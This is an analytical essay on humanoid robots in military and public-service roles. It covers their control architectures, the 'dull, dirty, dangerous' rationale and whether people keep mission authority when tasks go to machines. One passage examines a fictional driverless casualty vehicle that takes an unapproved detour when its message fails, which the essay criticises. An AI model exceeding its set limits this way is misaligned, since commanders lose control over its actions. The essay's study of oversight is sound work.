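# Humanoid robots in military and public service: the tasks given to machines and the authority kept by people

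## How humanoid robots work and how people control them

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so that it can work in places and with tools designed for people. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese output in 2025 at 12,800 humanoids, about 90 percent of the world total. Most were for training centres, research laboratories, logistics and manufacturing. Public bodies have also begun to test humanoids for tedious, filthy or life-threatening work. Armed forces are the most prominent of these bodies, with a US Army competition and a trial in Ukraine. Military research offices and state-owned arms makers supply much of the money and hardware. Police forces, border agencies and fire services are also interested.

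When a government sends a humanoid robot to do a person's dangerous job, the practical question is which decisions the robot makes and which a person makes. Officials and developers usually say that the robot carries out the task while people keep command of the mission. A task is a bounded piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as opening a door. A mission is the purpose that a set of tasks serves, with its limits on place, time, risk and force, such as searching a damaged building for survivors before nightfall. Theories of command address what it takes to keep command of a mission. The way engineers build and operate the robot determines what it decides. Here, "decides" means only that software settles a choice that no person makes at that moment.

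### The parts of the machine

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, define a full humanoid as a robot that walks on two legs, has sensors in its head, can use both arms together and has hands that can shift an object within their grip. Many machines called humanoids have only some of these features. Some roll on wheels, some are fixed to the floor, and some walk well but lack working fingers.

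Alex, a robot from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, is a convenient specimen because the US Office of Naval Research backs the project. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, a doctoral dissertation from that laboratory, gives it 29 degrees of freedom, meaning 29 independent ways in which its joints can move, plus six more in each five-fingered hand. Curry (2026), in *Meet ‘Alex’*, puts its weight at 85 kilograms with the battery. (Curry also writes that Alex has no legs, which cannot be true of every version, since Calvert documents it walking through doors in March 2026.)

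In a typical modern humanoid, an electric motor and gears drive each joint, and an encoder measures the joint's angle. Other sensors measure the body's tilt and acceleration and how hard the hands are pressing. The humanoid Alex has two ordinary colour cameras, set about as far apart as human eyes. When a robot reaches for an object, its hand blocks the head camera's view, so some makers also put cameras in the palms. The American company Figure does this and adds fingertip sensors that it says can detect a force of three grams.

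Unlike nearly every other working robot, a humanoid has to keep its balance. Lifting a crate moves the body's centre of gravity, and a step towards a shelf changes what the arms can reach, so the software must control walking and handling together. A fault that would only stop a wheeled vehicle can make a humanoid fall. Calvert reports that in early 2024, faults in the arms and lower-body data link of Nadia, IHMC's previous robot, often made it fall.

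Liu and colleagues point out that standing upright also uses energy, even when the robot is doing nothing. The motors and the onboard computer draw most of the battery's charge, and both give off heat. More computing power therefore shortens the working time and requires more cooling, which also uses power. One solution is to keep the computer off the robot. For the same 2024 trials, the IHMC team ran Nadia's perception and behaviour software on a laptop connected by cable. That is not a problem in a laboratory, but a robot in a collapsed building has to carry its computer or depend on a link to it.

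### From an order to a movement

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a company's account of its own product, describes one current design. The software has three layers, which run at different speeds. If someone tells the robot to walk to the dishwasher and open it, the top layer interprets the words and the camera images and breaks the job into a sequence of steps. It then passes a numerical summary of the current goal to the middle layer, without planning footfalls or finger positions. The middle layer, a set of learned skills, uses readings from the cameras, touch sensors and joints to set a target angle for every joint in the body 200 times a second. The bottom layer compares the body's actual position with its intended one 1,000 times a second and adjusts the motor commands so that the robot reaches its targets without falling over. Figure trained this bottom layer in simulation on more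 than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns pictures and words into movement. Engineers don't have to write out the steps for each new object, but they also can't read the steps beforehand. The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) quotes John Black of Brain Corp, a firm whose robots keep to narrow jobs such as cleaning floors. He calls these models a black box that does not behave the same way twice, and considers them nowhere near the necessary level of safety. Black's company sells the alternative, but engineers do have difficulty explaining what a trained network will do next.

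In the IHMC system, by contrast, a person writes the behaviour as a tree of small actions, such as walking to a spot, placing the hand relative to the door handle, and rotating it by a set number of degrees. Because the hand's position is defined relative to the handle, the same instructions still work when the door is somewhere else. The tree includes branches for foreseeable problems, so if the hand slips off, the robot goes back and grasps again. An operator can read the whole plan on a screen and edit it while the robot is running. An expert must write the behaviour, although Calvert measured less than two hours of active work to create a new door behaviour from scratch and reach its first success.

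With either method, the software that keeps the robot upright can work the same way regardless of where its commands come from. *OpenHLM* (2026) describes a two-level system in which the upper level, either a trained model or a person in a motion-capture suit, sends whole-body commands, typically ten a second. The developers of *Teleopit* (2026) recorded people steering a humanoid, trained models on the recordings, and then replaced the operator with a model without changing the rest of the control software.

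### Who decides what when a robot opens a door

Doors are a good and relevant test of these arrangements. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024), an earlier IHMC paper, states its purpose as using humanoids as "squad mates in urban operations", and identifies doors as a major gap in what they could do. The robot must stand within reach of the handle but clear of the swinging door, work the latch, hold the door open against its spring and walk through without hitting the frame.

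In direct teleoperation, a remote operator makes nearly all of those choices as they come up. In September 2022, the robot Nadia crossed rough ground, went through a push door, cleared debris and went through a second push door in seven minutes under human control. For the doors, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset. The robot's hands followed the operator's hand controllers, triggers opened and closed the grippers, and joysticks made the robot walk. The operator could not walk the robot and steer its arms at the same time. A second person often sat at a monitor and pressed buttons for preset arm positions. Software still kept the robot balanced, because no human can manage the leg motors by hand.

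Delay is one limit on this method. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, claims a lag of 80 to 100 milliseconds between an operator in a sensor suit and the robot that copies the movement, but has not disclosed how it measured this, according to UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026). The sense of touch is another limit, and is perhaps a worse one than delay when the robot handles doors.

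Under supervised autonomy, software chooses the robot's footsteps, grip and timing while a person watches and can step in. By August 2023, Nadia could push open a door and walk through in 36 seconds. It followed a sequence of actions that people had written and used a printed marker to locate the door. The operator's screen showed the robot's view of the door and a progress bar for each action.

The amount of work the supervisor does can vary a great deal. Two months earlier, the same robot had picked up a can of soup and put it down in 1 minute 50 seconds. Although it was executing a stored behaviour, the operator had to start each action, wait for it to finish, look at the fingers and repeat the grip when it failed.

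Drawing on earlier work on human-robot teams, Calvert writes that an operator can supervise a robot only if they can see what state it is in, predict what it will do next and redirect it. The IHMC interface helps with prediction by drawing a transparent copy of the robot's arm in its next position, blue if the arm can reach it and red if it cannot. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes research on similar tools for other machines, which let soldiers determine when an autonomous system has deviated, find out why and correct it. Without such tools, a supervisor can do little more than watch and try to press the stop button in time.

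Under full task autonomy, the robot gets through the door without help, whether or not someone is watching. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a network in simulation to do this from camera images and the robot's joint readings, and compared it with teleoperators who used the same balance software. The network succeeded in 83 percent of attempts, operators with more than three months of full-time experience in 80 percent, and people with less than a day's practice in 60 percent. The lead over the experts is too small to mean much, but the network was also 23 to 32 percent faster. The operators misjudged the springs in the handle and hinge, and they struggled to follow the arc of a swinging door, because the headset gave them no sense of the forces involved. Human control therefore does not guarantee better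 work, which is a serious argument for leaving the task to the machine.

Other autonomous results are impressive but narrower. The robot in *HDMI* (2025) completed 67 consecutive door runs over 34 minutes before it failed. IHMC's fastest passage through a door, in March 2024, took 14 seconds. That July, Nadia attempted three doors in succession, cleared two and fell after opening the third. The researchers picked the doors in these tests. Xue and colleagues placed their robot one metre from the door, roughly square to it, before each attempt, and a person had already decided that the door should be opened.

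| Decision | Direct teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Full task autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open this door | Person | Person | Person, beforehand |
| Where to stand and how to grip | Person | Software, open to correction | Software |
| When to begin the next step | Person | Software or person | Software |
| Whether the attempt has failed | Person | Both | Software |
| How to stay upright | Software | Software | Software |

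The top row was secure in these experiments, but it becomes less secure when the door does not open. Calvert lists three ways a resilient robot might respond to a failed attempt: repeat the action, vary the grip, or abandon the mission and do something else. The first two are part of the task. The third is a decision about the mission, but a programmer could put it in the same branch of the tree as the others.

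### What to ask of a demonstration

A single demonstration can include all of these modes. In June 2021, IHMC's Atlas robot went through a mock building in 22 minutes and put a dummy pipe bomb in a bin. It crossed the rubble and opened the doors automatically, while a person in a headset steered its arms to clear debris. Calvert describes this mixture openly, but a shorter film of the run without the explanation could have made the robot look independent, because its body moves under the same balance software whoever gives the orders.

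Mixing automation with human control is often good engineering. The team can automate what works and leave the awkward parts to a person, and recordings of the person's movements can later train a model. It becomes a problem when the audience does not know how the robot is controlled. MERICS judges that the humanoids in impressive corporate videos seldom act autonomously in real time, and that most follow a stored routine or a remote operator. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense told The Standard much the same about the humanoids people see. A person off to the side steered Neo, a household robot that the company 1X launched in October 2025.

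To judge a filmed demonstration, a viewer needs to know whether people out of shot were moving the robot's limbs, starting each step or only standing by, and how many attempts it took. Figure's film of Helix 02 shows four minutes of dishwasher work, 61 actions in all, which the company describes as free of human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or count of attempts, and that it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. Advance preparation also matters. The doors in the 2021 run carried printed markers, and the software used each marker's number to determine whether to push or pull. An unprepared building has no such markers. For public service, it also matters where the computer was and what the robot would have done if the connection had dropped.

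A December 2026 film broadcast by Chinese state television shows a humanoid from Norinco, the state-owned arms maker, crawling under obstacles, laying a dummy demolition charge and gesturing to three four-legged robots. In a second sequence, another humanoid copies the movements of a journalist wearing a motion-capture suit. Norinco's spokesman said that the robot could also patrol autonomously. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) reports that nobody has independently verified the patrol claim and that the filmed demonstration relied on control by suit. If that is right, the film is fair evidence that a person can remotely use such a robot to place a charge on a test ground, but the only evidence for autonomous patrol is the spokesman's statement.

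## What makes a task dull, dirty or dangerous

Roboticists and military planners commonly describe the work that robots should take over as "dull, dirty or dangerous". The idea is as old as the industrial robot. Joseph Engelberger, who brought the first one to market, looked for tasks that harmed people, according to Smithsonian Magazine, which cites the Robotic Industries Association. At General Motors his machine, the Unimate, lifted red-hot castings and placed them in cooling liquid. By the early 1980s the wording was close to today's. In *The Robotics Revolution*, a magazine article that followed a trade conference in Detroit, Roberts (1982) called dirty, dangerous or difficult work "3-D jobs", also mentioned dull and dehumanizing work, and expected robots to take over. Robots also appealed on cost, since Roberts put the cost of running one at about $6 an hour, against about $16 for a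 plant worker.

The military version of the phrase developed around aircraft. The foreword to Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs*, a history of American drones, quotes a 1944 memo in which the head of the US Army Air Forces, General Arnold, wrote that using machines against the enemy meant "saving lives at the outset". Soon after the war, pilotless B-17 bombers flew through the clouds from nuclear tests, and *Unmanned Aviation*, another history, traces the "dirty" part of the phrase to those flights. By 2001 Pentagon planners treated the three words as a common way to sort missions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) gives one example of each: a hovering drone that does the work of ten sentries, a survey of contaminated ground, and an attack on enemy air defences. *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, an article from DVIDS,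 the US military's media service, describes a later plan that also covered robots on land and at sea.

### What the three words mean

Few robotics papers that use the phrase "dull, dirty, dangerous" define it. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, searched three databases for peer-reviewed robotics papers in English that used the phrase between 1980 and 2024, and kept 919. A program extracted each sentence containing the words, along with the three sentences before and after it, and one of the researchers recorded by hand the jobs, tasks and definitions in each passage. Twenty-five papers (2.7 percent) defined any of the three words, 80 (8.7 percent) named a specific job, and 194 (21 percent) cited a source for the phrase. The sample excludes books and government reports, so it doesn't show how often military planners define their terms, but many of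 the definitions found concern military aircraft.

The jobs these papers named most often were pilot, soldier and farmer, which are whole occupations rather than single tasks. A soldier's work may include unloading trucks and deciding whether to shoot, and a robot fit for unloading may be unfit to make that decision.

Dull work wears down attention because it is long, repetitive or uneventful. Nakajima and colleagues report that social scientists also associate it with a lack of autonomy, meaning that workers have little say in how they do the job. Military writers care more about how fatigue affects the mission. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) gives the example of B-2 bomber crews who flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia in 1999. Commanders added a third pilot to each crew and still expected 40 hours to be the limit.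 The roadmap contrasts these flights with those of the Predator drone, which had flown day-long missions over Afghanistan and Iraq almost continuously for nearly two years. It credits the "sustained alertness of machines", but crews in the United States were flying those Predators on a four-hour duty cycle, and the drone had made it possible for them to change shifts during a mission.

Dirty work contaminates or degrades the person who does it. In military writing, the word nearly always refers to chemical, biological or radioactive contamination. Sociologists also use it for stigma. Nakajima and colleagues use the sociologist Everett Hughes's definition of dirty work as work that carries a physical, social or moral taint, which can include a prison officer's job even if the prison is clean. Stigma varies with country and period, and so does the amount of contamination that an employer will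 tolerate. In 1948, after two years of sending pilotless aircraft into nuclear clouds, the US Air Force decided that the risk to crews was "manageable" and returned to using pilots. The pilots wore lead suits weighing 60 pounds (27 kilograms). According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, some died because the suits trapped them after a crash, and others died from the long-term effects of radiation.

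Dangerous work injures or kills people. Statisticians usually count injuries per 10,000 workers, but some estimates put the share of injuries missing from official databases as high as 70 percent. Rates can also mislead for very small occupations. A few deaths would make elephant training look like one of the deadliest jobs in the United States, though in most years no trainers die. In war, the differences in risk can be too large for these problems to matter. During the Second World War, one American reconnaissance group lost 25 percent of its pilots in North Africa, while bomber crews over Germany lost 5 percent.

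### The argument for sending the robot

People who use the phrase to recommend a robot are relying on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. The task harms the person who does it.
2. A robot can do the task well enough.
3. Losing a robot is acceptable.
4. So the robot should do the task.

*Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said that robots would improve working life if they mainly took unpleasant or dangerous jobs and if the new jobs that came with them were better. The phrase "dull, dirty or dangerous" leaves out the second condition.

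Outsiders are poor judges of which work people would be glad to lose. Nakajima and colleagues looked at refuse collection in the United States, where the rate of injury and illness is 3.6 times the national average and 57 percent of workers report continually making repetitive motions. The collectors also valued the variety of their tasks and the company of their crews. A truck with a mechanical arm spares their backs, but it leaves one driver alone in the cab with a joystick. An aircraft mechanic might similarly object to a robot that took over the interesting half of the job. Such objections have much less force when the work kills people. A soldier may be proud of clearing mines, but that is a poor reason to keep sending a person if a machine can go instead.

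Automation can also shift the dull part of a task to someone else. Driverless cars depend on remote technicians who help when a car gets stuck, though few people outside the companies knew about them when the cars first appeared. A humanoid sentry with a human supervisor would create a similar job, because someone would still have to watch the quiet gate on a screen.

Whether a robot does a task well enough depends on the surroundings and on how serious a mistake would be. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) lists qualities that factories valued in robots, such as tirelessness and resistance to hostile environments, and abilities that robots lacked, such as reacting to unforeseen events. Factories dealt with such events by designing the workplace to prevent them. A fire chief cannot do that in a burning warehouse, so the conditions that make a robot attractive there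 also make it most likely to fail.

Robots have improved enormously since 1981, but even the door-opening network that Xue and colleagues trained failed about one attempt in six. A robot that fails to open a door may only need to try again, but the same error rate would be intolerable in judging whether an approaching driver is a threat. Still, the robot should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the work, who may be exhausted or frightened. Sometimes nobody would go otherwise, and then even a mediocre robot could be well worth sending.

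Almost everyone accepts that a wrecked machine is better than a dead firefighter, but the machine still costs money. In 2001 the Office of the Secretary of Defense conceded that serious comparisons showed little saving in buying drones instead of crewed aircraft, because the cost of ground equipment typically offset the saving from omitting the cockpit. If a robot is lost, its mission may also fail. For example, if it was carrying the only medical supplies to a cut-off unit, the people there go without them.

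### When someone else bears the risk

Commanders may be willing to order riskier missions when they stand to lose a machine rather than a person. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, and the United States stopped flying crewed reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory. The Air Force turned to drones and lost seven of them over China between 1965 and 1971. In 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that these losses went "virtually unnoticed" and counted the milder political consequences as an advantage. A critic could argue from the same history that the prospect of losing a pilot had discouraged provocative flights, and that using empty aircraft removed that discouragement. This is a single case, and the drones were lost over a different country from the U-2, so it cannot show how strong the effect is.

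In ground operations, the worry is about the people who live where the robot is sent. Suppose a commander has weak intelligence about an apartment block and would not risk six soldiers to raid it. With a robot available, the commander orders the raid. The soldiers are no worse off, but the robot enters the homes of residents whom the commander would otherwise have left alone.

The main reply is that a commander can use the robot's expendability to protect those residents. A soldier who sees a hand go into a coat has perhaps a second to decide, and may shoot out of fear. A robot has no life to defend, so its commander can order it to wait, even if that means losing it. Fire services could send a machine to search for a trapped person in a building too unstable for a crew. Both effects are plausible, and much depends on whether commanders use the robot to wait longer before using force or to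 carry out more raids.

Using a robot can shift danger to other people even when the orders stay the same. A humanoid as heavy as IHMC's Alex could badly injure someone if it fell on a staircase. A robot that returns from a contaminated area brings some of the contamination back to the people who clean it. After the nuclear-cloud flights, ground crews hosed down the pilotless aircraft and used mechanical arms to remove the samples, to limit their exposure. Such precautions often work, and keeping people off the staircase would protect them from a falling robot. In an evacuated building there may be no bystanders to protect. The amount of danger shifted to others therefore has to be worked out for each place, and it can be close to zero.

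### Harm to the worker and harm by the worker

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the robot also does no more harm to other people than the person it replaces would. The terms "dull", "dirty" and "dangerous" do not help to check this, because they describe what the work does to the worker. Dullness is a partial exception, since a bored sentry endangers the people he guards. The sociologists' idea of moral taint also comes close to covering harm to others, but it describes only the stigma attached to the worker.

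Firing a mortar, a short tube that throws explosive bombs in a high arc, is dangerous for the crew because the enemy can work out where the bombs came from and shoot back. The argument as written therefore makes this task as suitable for a robot as carrying water through a minefield. Military writers have long used "dangerous" in this way. The 2001 roadmap's example of a dangerous task was an attack. A definition published by De Boisboissel in 2015, one of those Nakajima and colleagues collected, begins with the soldier's safety. It also treats danger as a reason to automate so that a system can shoot faster, dealing with several targets and with a target before it strikes.

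The phrase's omission of harm to others mattered less when the machine was a reconnaissance aircraft with nobody near it, but humanoids are often meant to work around people. Defenders of the phrase can argue that it was never meant to cover such harm, which is a matter for the law on weapons and the rules on police force. That argument is fair if officials use the phrase only to pick out tasks worth studying, but not if they use it to justify giving a task to a machine.

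Scoring the harms separately makes the difference easier to see. The scores below are the author's own estimates, not measurements, and run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Danger to others includes harm from doing the task badly and from doing it as intended. Judgement required means how much the task depends on choices that nobody can settle beforehand and that are hard to undo. Breaching means forcing a way through a wall, door or obstacle, often with explosives.

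| Task | Usual label | Danger to the worker | Danger to others | Judgement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying crates at a depot | Dull | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft maintenance | Dull, dirty | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Firefighting | Dirty, dangerous | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Reconnaissance | Dangerous, sometimes dull | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Checkpoint duty | Dull, dangerous | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Breaching | Dangerous | 5 | 4 | 4 |
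| Firing a mortar | Dangerous | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Carrying crates is the easiest task to hand over to a robot, even though the risk to workers at a depot is mostly back injury. If the depot comes under shellfire, the danger to the worker rises to 5 while the other two scores barely change, and the case for a robot becomes very strong. Reconnaissance is also a good candidate because observing something seldom hurts anyone, but its score of 2 for harm would have to rise if an artillery unit fired on whatever the robot reported.

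The usual label for aircraft maintenance makes it sound mild, but a badly tightened fitting can bring down an aircraft with everyone aboard. It scores lower on judgement than on danger to others because a second mechanic can inspect the work before take-off. At a checkpoint, a guard may be bored for hours and then have a few seconds to make a decision that determines whether a driver lives, with no chance for anyone else to check it first. In firefighting, most of the danger to others comes from what the worker fails to do, such as missing a child in a back bedroom.

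Adding up each row would be a mistake, because the total would count danger to a mortar crew the same way as danger to the people it fires on. A greater risk to either group could then strengthen the case for a robot.

The scores also depend on what a planner counts as part of a task. Dropping a bomb into a mortar tube takes almost no judgement; the 5 comes from choosing the target and when to fire. An army could have a robot load the mortar and a person make those choices, or have a robot place a breaching charge and a person decide whether to set it off. This division protects people behind the wall only if the person deciding can find out who is there and has time to refuse.

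## What it means for a human to keep authority over a mission

Mission authority is the right and the practical power to set a mission's aim and limits, change them and stop the mission. A person who decides only whether to set off a breaching charge holds a small part of it. Suppose a lieutenant has six soldiers, a humanoid robot and a shelled house that may have survivors in it. Her authority over the search has six parts:

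- Setting the aim: she decides that the purpose is to find survivors and get them out.
- Setting limits: the search must end by nightfall, and nobody may use the damaged staircase.
- Assigning tasks: the robot takes the ground floor, and two soldiers take the outbuildings.
- Approving exceptions: someone hears knocking upstairs, and she allows one trip up the staircase while the limit stays in force for everyone else.
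- Changing the plan: rubble blocks the hallway, so she sends the robot round to the back door.
- Stopping: she calls everyone out, whether or not the search is complete.

Several people can share authority over a mission. A colonel may set the aim, and a sergeant may assign the tasks. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Australian military doctrine makes a related distinction between command and control. Command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, as well as leading and making decisions. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. A soldier who steers a robot down a hallway during a search therefore controls the robot without commanding the search.

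American doctrine also limits command to a person with a recognised right to it. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* quotes the 2019 manual, under which only "a properly designated commander" may exercise authority over forces. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* notes that the same manual no longer defines "authority" as a separate term.

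### The right to decide and the ability to decide

Formal authority is the right to decide, while effective authority is the knowledge, time and means to do so. If a robot needs two seconds to force a door, and the lieutenant needs ten to work out from the video what it is about to do, she cannot stop it in time, even though she has the right to.

People lost effective authority over missions long before robots were involved. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, give several examples from earlier wars. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, British forces struggled to judge how the battle was going, which made it hard to change the plan. In 2015, American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame poor intelligence and communication. Commanders had the right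 to call off the strike but lacked the information that would have led them to do so. A fair comparison is therefore between human control over a robot and the imperfect control that commanders have now, which Madison and colleagues call acceptable but not absolute.

Someone with no formal authority can also have effective authority. In IHMC's behaviour trees, for example, whoever writes the branch for a jammed door decides whether the robot tries again, breaks the door or gives up. That programmer may work for a contractor in another country and know nothing about the house, the survivors or when night will fall.

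### Four terms that mean something else

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve an action before it happens, and "on the loop" when a person can stop an action that would otherwise proceed. Both terms describe when someone can intervene in a single action, not who sets the aim. A private who presses "approve" at every door is in the loop, although he cannot change the purpose of the search. The lieutenant may approve none of the doors and still hold full mission authority, provided that she can find out what is happening and step in.

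Companies sometimes use "human in the loop" more loosely. In Boston Dynamics' presentation *resilient human machine teams*, a speaker equates the term with a human in control, and gives the example of one operator using Spot, the firm's four-legged robot, to clear a building or serve a warrant. With a warrant, much of the authority over the mission belongs to people who are nowhere near the robot. A judge has usually decided which address the police may enter and what they may look for, and a senior officer decides when they go in. The operator may have no say in these decisions, even with complete control of Spot.

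The demand for meaningful human control concerns the quality of human involvement. It grew out of concern over autonomous weapons, which US Directive 3000.09 defines as systems that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Madison and colleagues trace the demand to two premises: that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not acceptable control. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions tend to share: operators with enough training and information, the means and time to intervene, a system that testing has shown to be predictable and reliable, and a framework for accountability.

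Most of that list would also serve as a test of effective authority. But authority is broader in scope, since a gunner could have meaningful control over every shot in a mission whose purpose he had no part in choosing. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "meaningful human control".

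Mission command is a way of using authority. *Army Futures Leveraging Mission Command for Effective Soldier, Robot Teams* (Lafontaine, 2019) describes it as an approach in which the commander sets the central intent and subordinates decide how best to achieve it. A lieutenant who dictates every step of a search still has authority over the mission but is not practising mission command. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command.

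### Two proposals for commanding machines

Hepworth and colleagues want armies to extend mission command to robots. A person would state the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and the machine would choose the method. They call this "meaningful human command" and want it to replace meaningful human control. They argue that continuous control depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack, and that it slows a machine bought partly for its speed. They also find it paradoxical to deploy an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy to satisfy a requirement for control.

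The main illustration is a fictional story about a driverless ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden under trees. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure to detection rises above a nominal limit, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the order back. On the way, it raises too much dust, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey time, and reports this. Then it meets a fallen tree, and a detour would add 7 percent. Its message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives, partway along.

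The 5 percent rule is the most useful part of the story because it turns the approval of exceptions into something engineers can build and testers can check. But Hepworth and colleagues count the detour as a success for mission command, which seems too generous. The vehicle started the detour on its own, and the commander's later approval could not undo the part already driven. The detour is easy to forgive because it helped a wounded man. If the commander had ruled it out because it passed through a street full of families, the same behaviour would look like disobedience.

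The paper also rates how well six principles of mission command suit machines. It starts from a 2020 assessment by Bunker, who gave a yes to risk acceptance, a no to mutual trust, and "yes and no" to shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, meaning independent action within that intent. Hepworth and colleagues raise all four mixed ratings to yes, but they define "understanding" as a commander's functional confidence in the machine and keep initiative within bounds. Much of their support comes from a vehicle they imagined, which is weak evidence about real vehicles. They also concede that researchers have neither defined nor measured the machine's half of a shared understanding.

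In this scheme, a machine that receives part of the mission can divide it and hand pieces to other machines. That would move the assigning of tasks, one of the six parts of mission authority, from people to software. The commander might agree to this in advance, but would then need a way to find out which machine was doing what.

Madison and colleagues write about headquarters software, such as programs that quickly generate many possible plans. They also describe the routines that already make a commander's authority effective. After receiving an order, a subordinate gives a confirmation brief, restating the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, the subordinate explains the detailed plan, including routes, timings and risks, and the commander can correct it. Field reports, staff exercises, and rules of engagement reviewed by military lawyers also help. If an army adds a robot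 without finding an equivalent for these routines, the commander keeps formal authority but loses some actual control over the mission.

They warn that artificial intelligence could reduce people to supervising its output without enough understanding to intervene. Their proposed remedy includes OpsVision, a design concept for a mixed-reality display that would combine maps, timings and intelligence in one view. They report no trial of it.

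Part of their vision would make the problem worse. They expect the new tools to let fewer staff make more decisions, and they acknowledge that faster data processing leaves less time for each one. They argue that a smaller staff makes it easier to trace who decided what. That may be true, but staff officers also notice when a plan is bad. A commander choosing from three machine-made plans may never learn about a fourth that the software rejected. The same applies to the three routes in the casualty vehicle story.

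### The argument that task and command come apart

Lafontaine's article contains an early version of the claim that robots can take over tasks while people keep command. A computer scientist on an Army programme for commanding robots said that soldiers would concentrate on complex decisions while robots took on jobs such as reconnaissance over large areas. Lafontaine gives the Army's aim as having humans in control and making the decisions. The reasoning behind such statements runs as follows:

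1. Doing a task requires no say over the ends that it serves.
2. People set those ends.
3. So delegating tasks to a robot leaves command intact.

This argument is sound for closing a valve. The robot does not need to know whether the purpose is to cut off fuel to a fire or save water, and someone can check the valve afterwards. The second premise is also true of most orders. The first premise is doubtful whenever an order leaves the robot a choice and the right option depends on the purpose.

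The order "search the building and report who is inside" is close to what developers have in mind. GSMinfo's *Армія США обрала робота Alex для дослідження небезпечних місій*, a Ukrainian technology report, describes IHMC's hope that Alex will approach a building, open its doors and assess the inside before people go in. The table assumes an unarmed humanoid under supervised autonomy, given only this order.

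| Choice hidden in the order | What the right answer depends on | Who makes the choice if the order leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to force a locked door | The damage, the urgency, and who may be standing behind it | The programmer who wrote the rule for jammed doors, or a supervisor who reacts in time |
| When a room counts as searched | Whether people may be hiding in cupboards or the loft | The engineers who set the coverage rule |
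| What counts as a weapon | Whether a false alarm or a miss would do more harm | The people who chose the training images and the alarm threshold |
| How to react to a frightened occupant | Whether finishing the search is worth the risk to that person | The trained network, or a supervisor who reacts in time |
| Whether to stay with an injured person | How many others may need finding | Nobody, unless a programmer foresaw the case |
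| When to withdraw | The value of the unsearched rooms compared with the robot | The programmer who set the battery and damage limits |

Deciding what counts as a weapon seems the most technical of these choices. A typical detector gives each object a score, and an engineer sets the threshold above which the robot reports a weapon. If the detector misreads 5 percent of harmless objects as weapons at one setting, and the house contains 40 harmless objects such as phones, torches and power tools, the lieutenant should expect two false reports (40 × 0.05). A higher threshold would produce fewer false reports, but the robot would miss more real guns.

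If the lieutenant is looking for gunmen before her soldiers go in, a missed gunman could kill one of them, so two false reports are acceptable. If she is counting families for an evacuation, a false report could bring nervous soldiers through the door with their rifles raised. No single threshold suits both missions, so whoever sets it is making a decision about the mission. Robert Griffin of IHMC told Military Times that nobody with "a modicum of ethics" would want these robots to make life-or-death decisions. An unarmed robot on a search makes no such decisions directly, but its report of an armed man in the back bedroom may determine what the soldiers do next.

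A frightened occupant comes out of a bedroom and shouts at the robot to leave. It could stop, back away, play a recorded message or step round him towards the last room. If it steps round him, it completes the search, but he may panic and grapple with an 85-kilogram machine at the top of a staircase. If it backs away, it may miss someone in the last room. The order doesn't specify which risk the lieutenant would rather take.

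The first premise is therefore false for this order as worded. A defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that people make the choices that depend on the mission's ends, either beforehand or as they arise. The lieutenant could tell the robot to leave locked doors alone, to send a picture of anything in a person's hands instead of labelling it, to halt and call her if anyone objects, and to come out when the battery falls to 30 percent. The robot would then decide far less by itself. But she would have to think of these situations in advance and answer the robot's calls, and no list of instructions will cover everything.

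Hepworth and colleagues credit the phrase "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed something like this list. Devitt called it "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what doctors should do if the patient can no longer be asked. A robot's factory settings could work the same way if the commander knows what they are and can change them before the mission, because she then accepts the settings when she accepts the robot. If the settings are hidden in a supplier's software, the supplier has made the decision, even if the commander is formally in charge.

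### Soldiers get incomplete orders too

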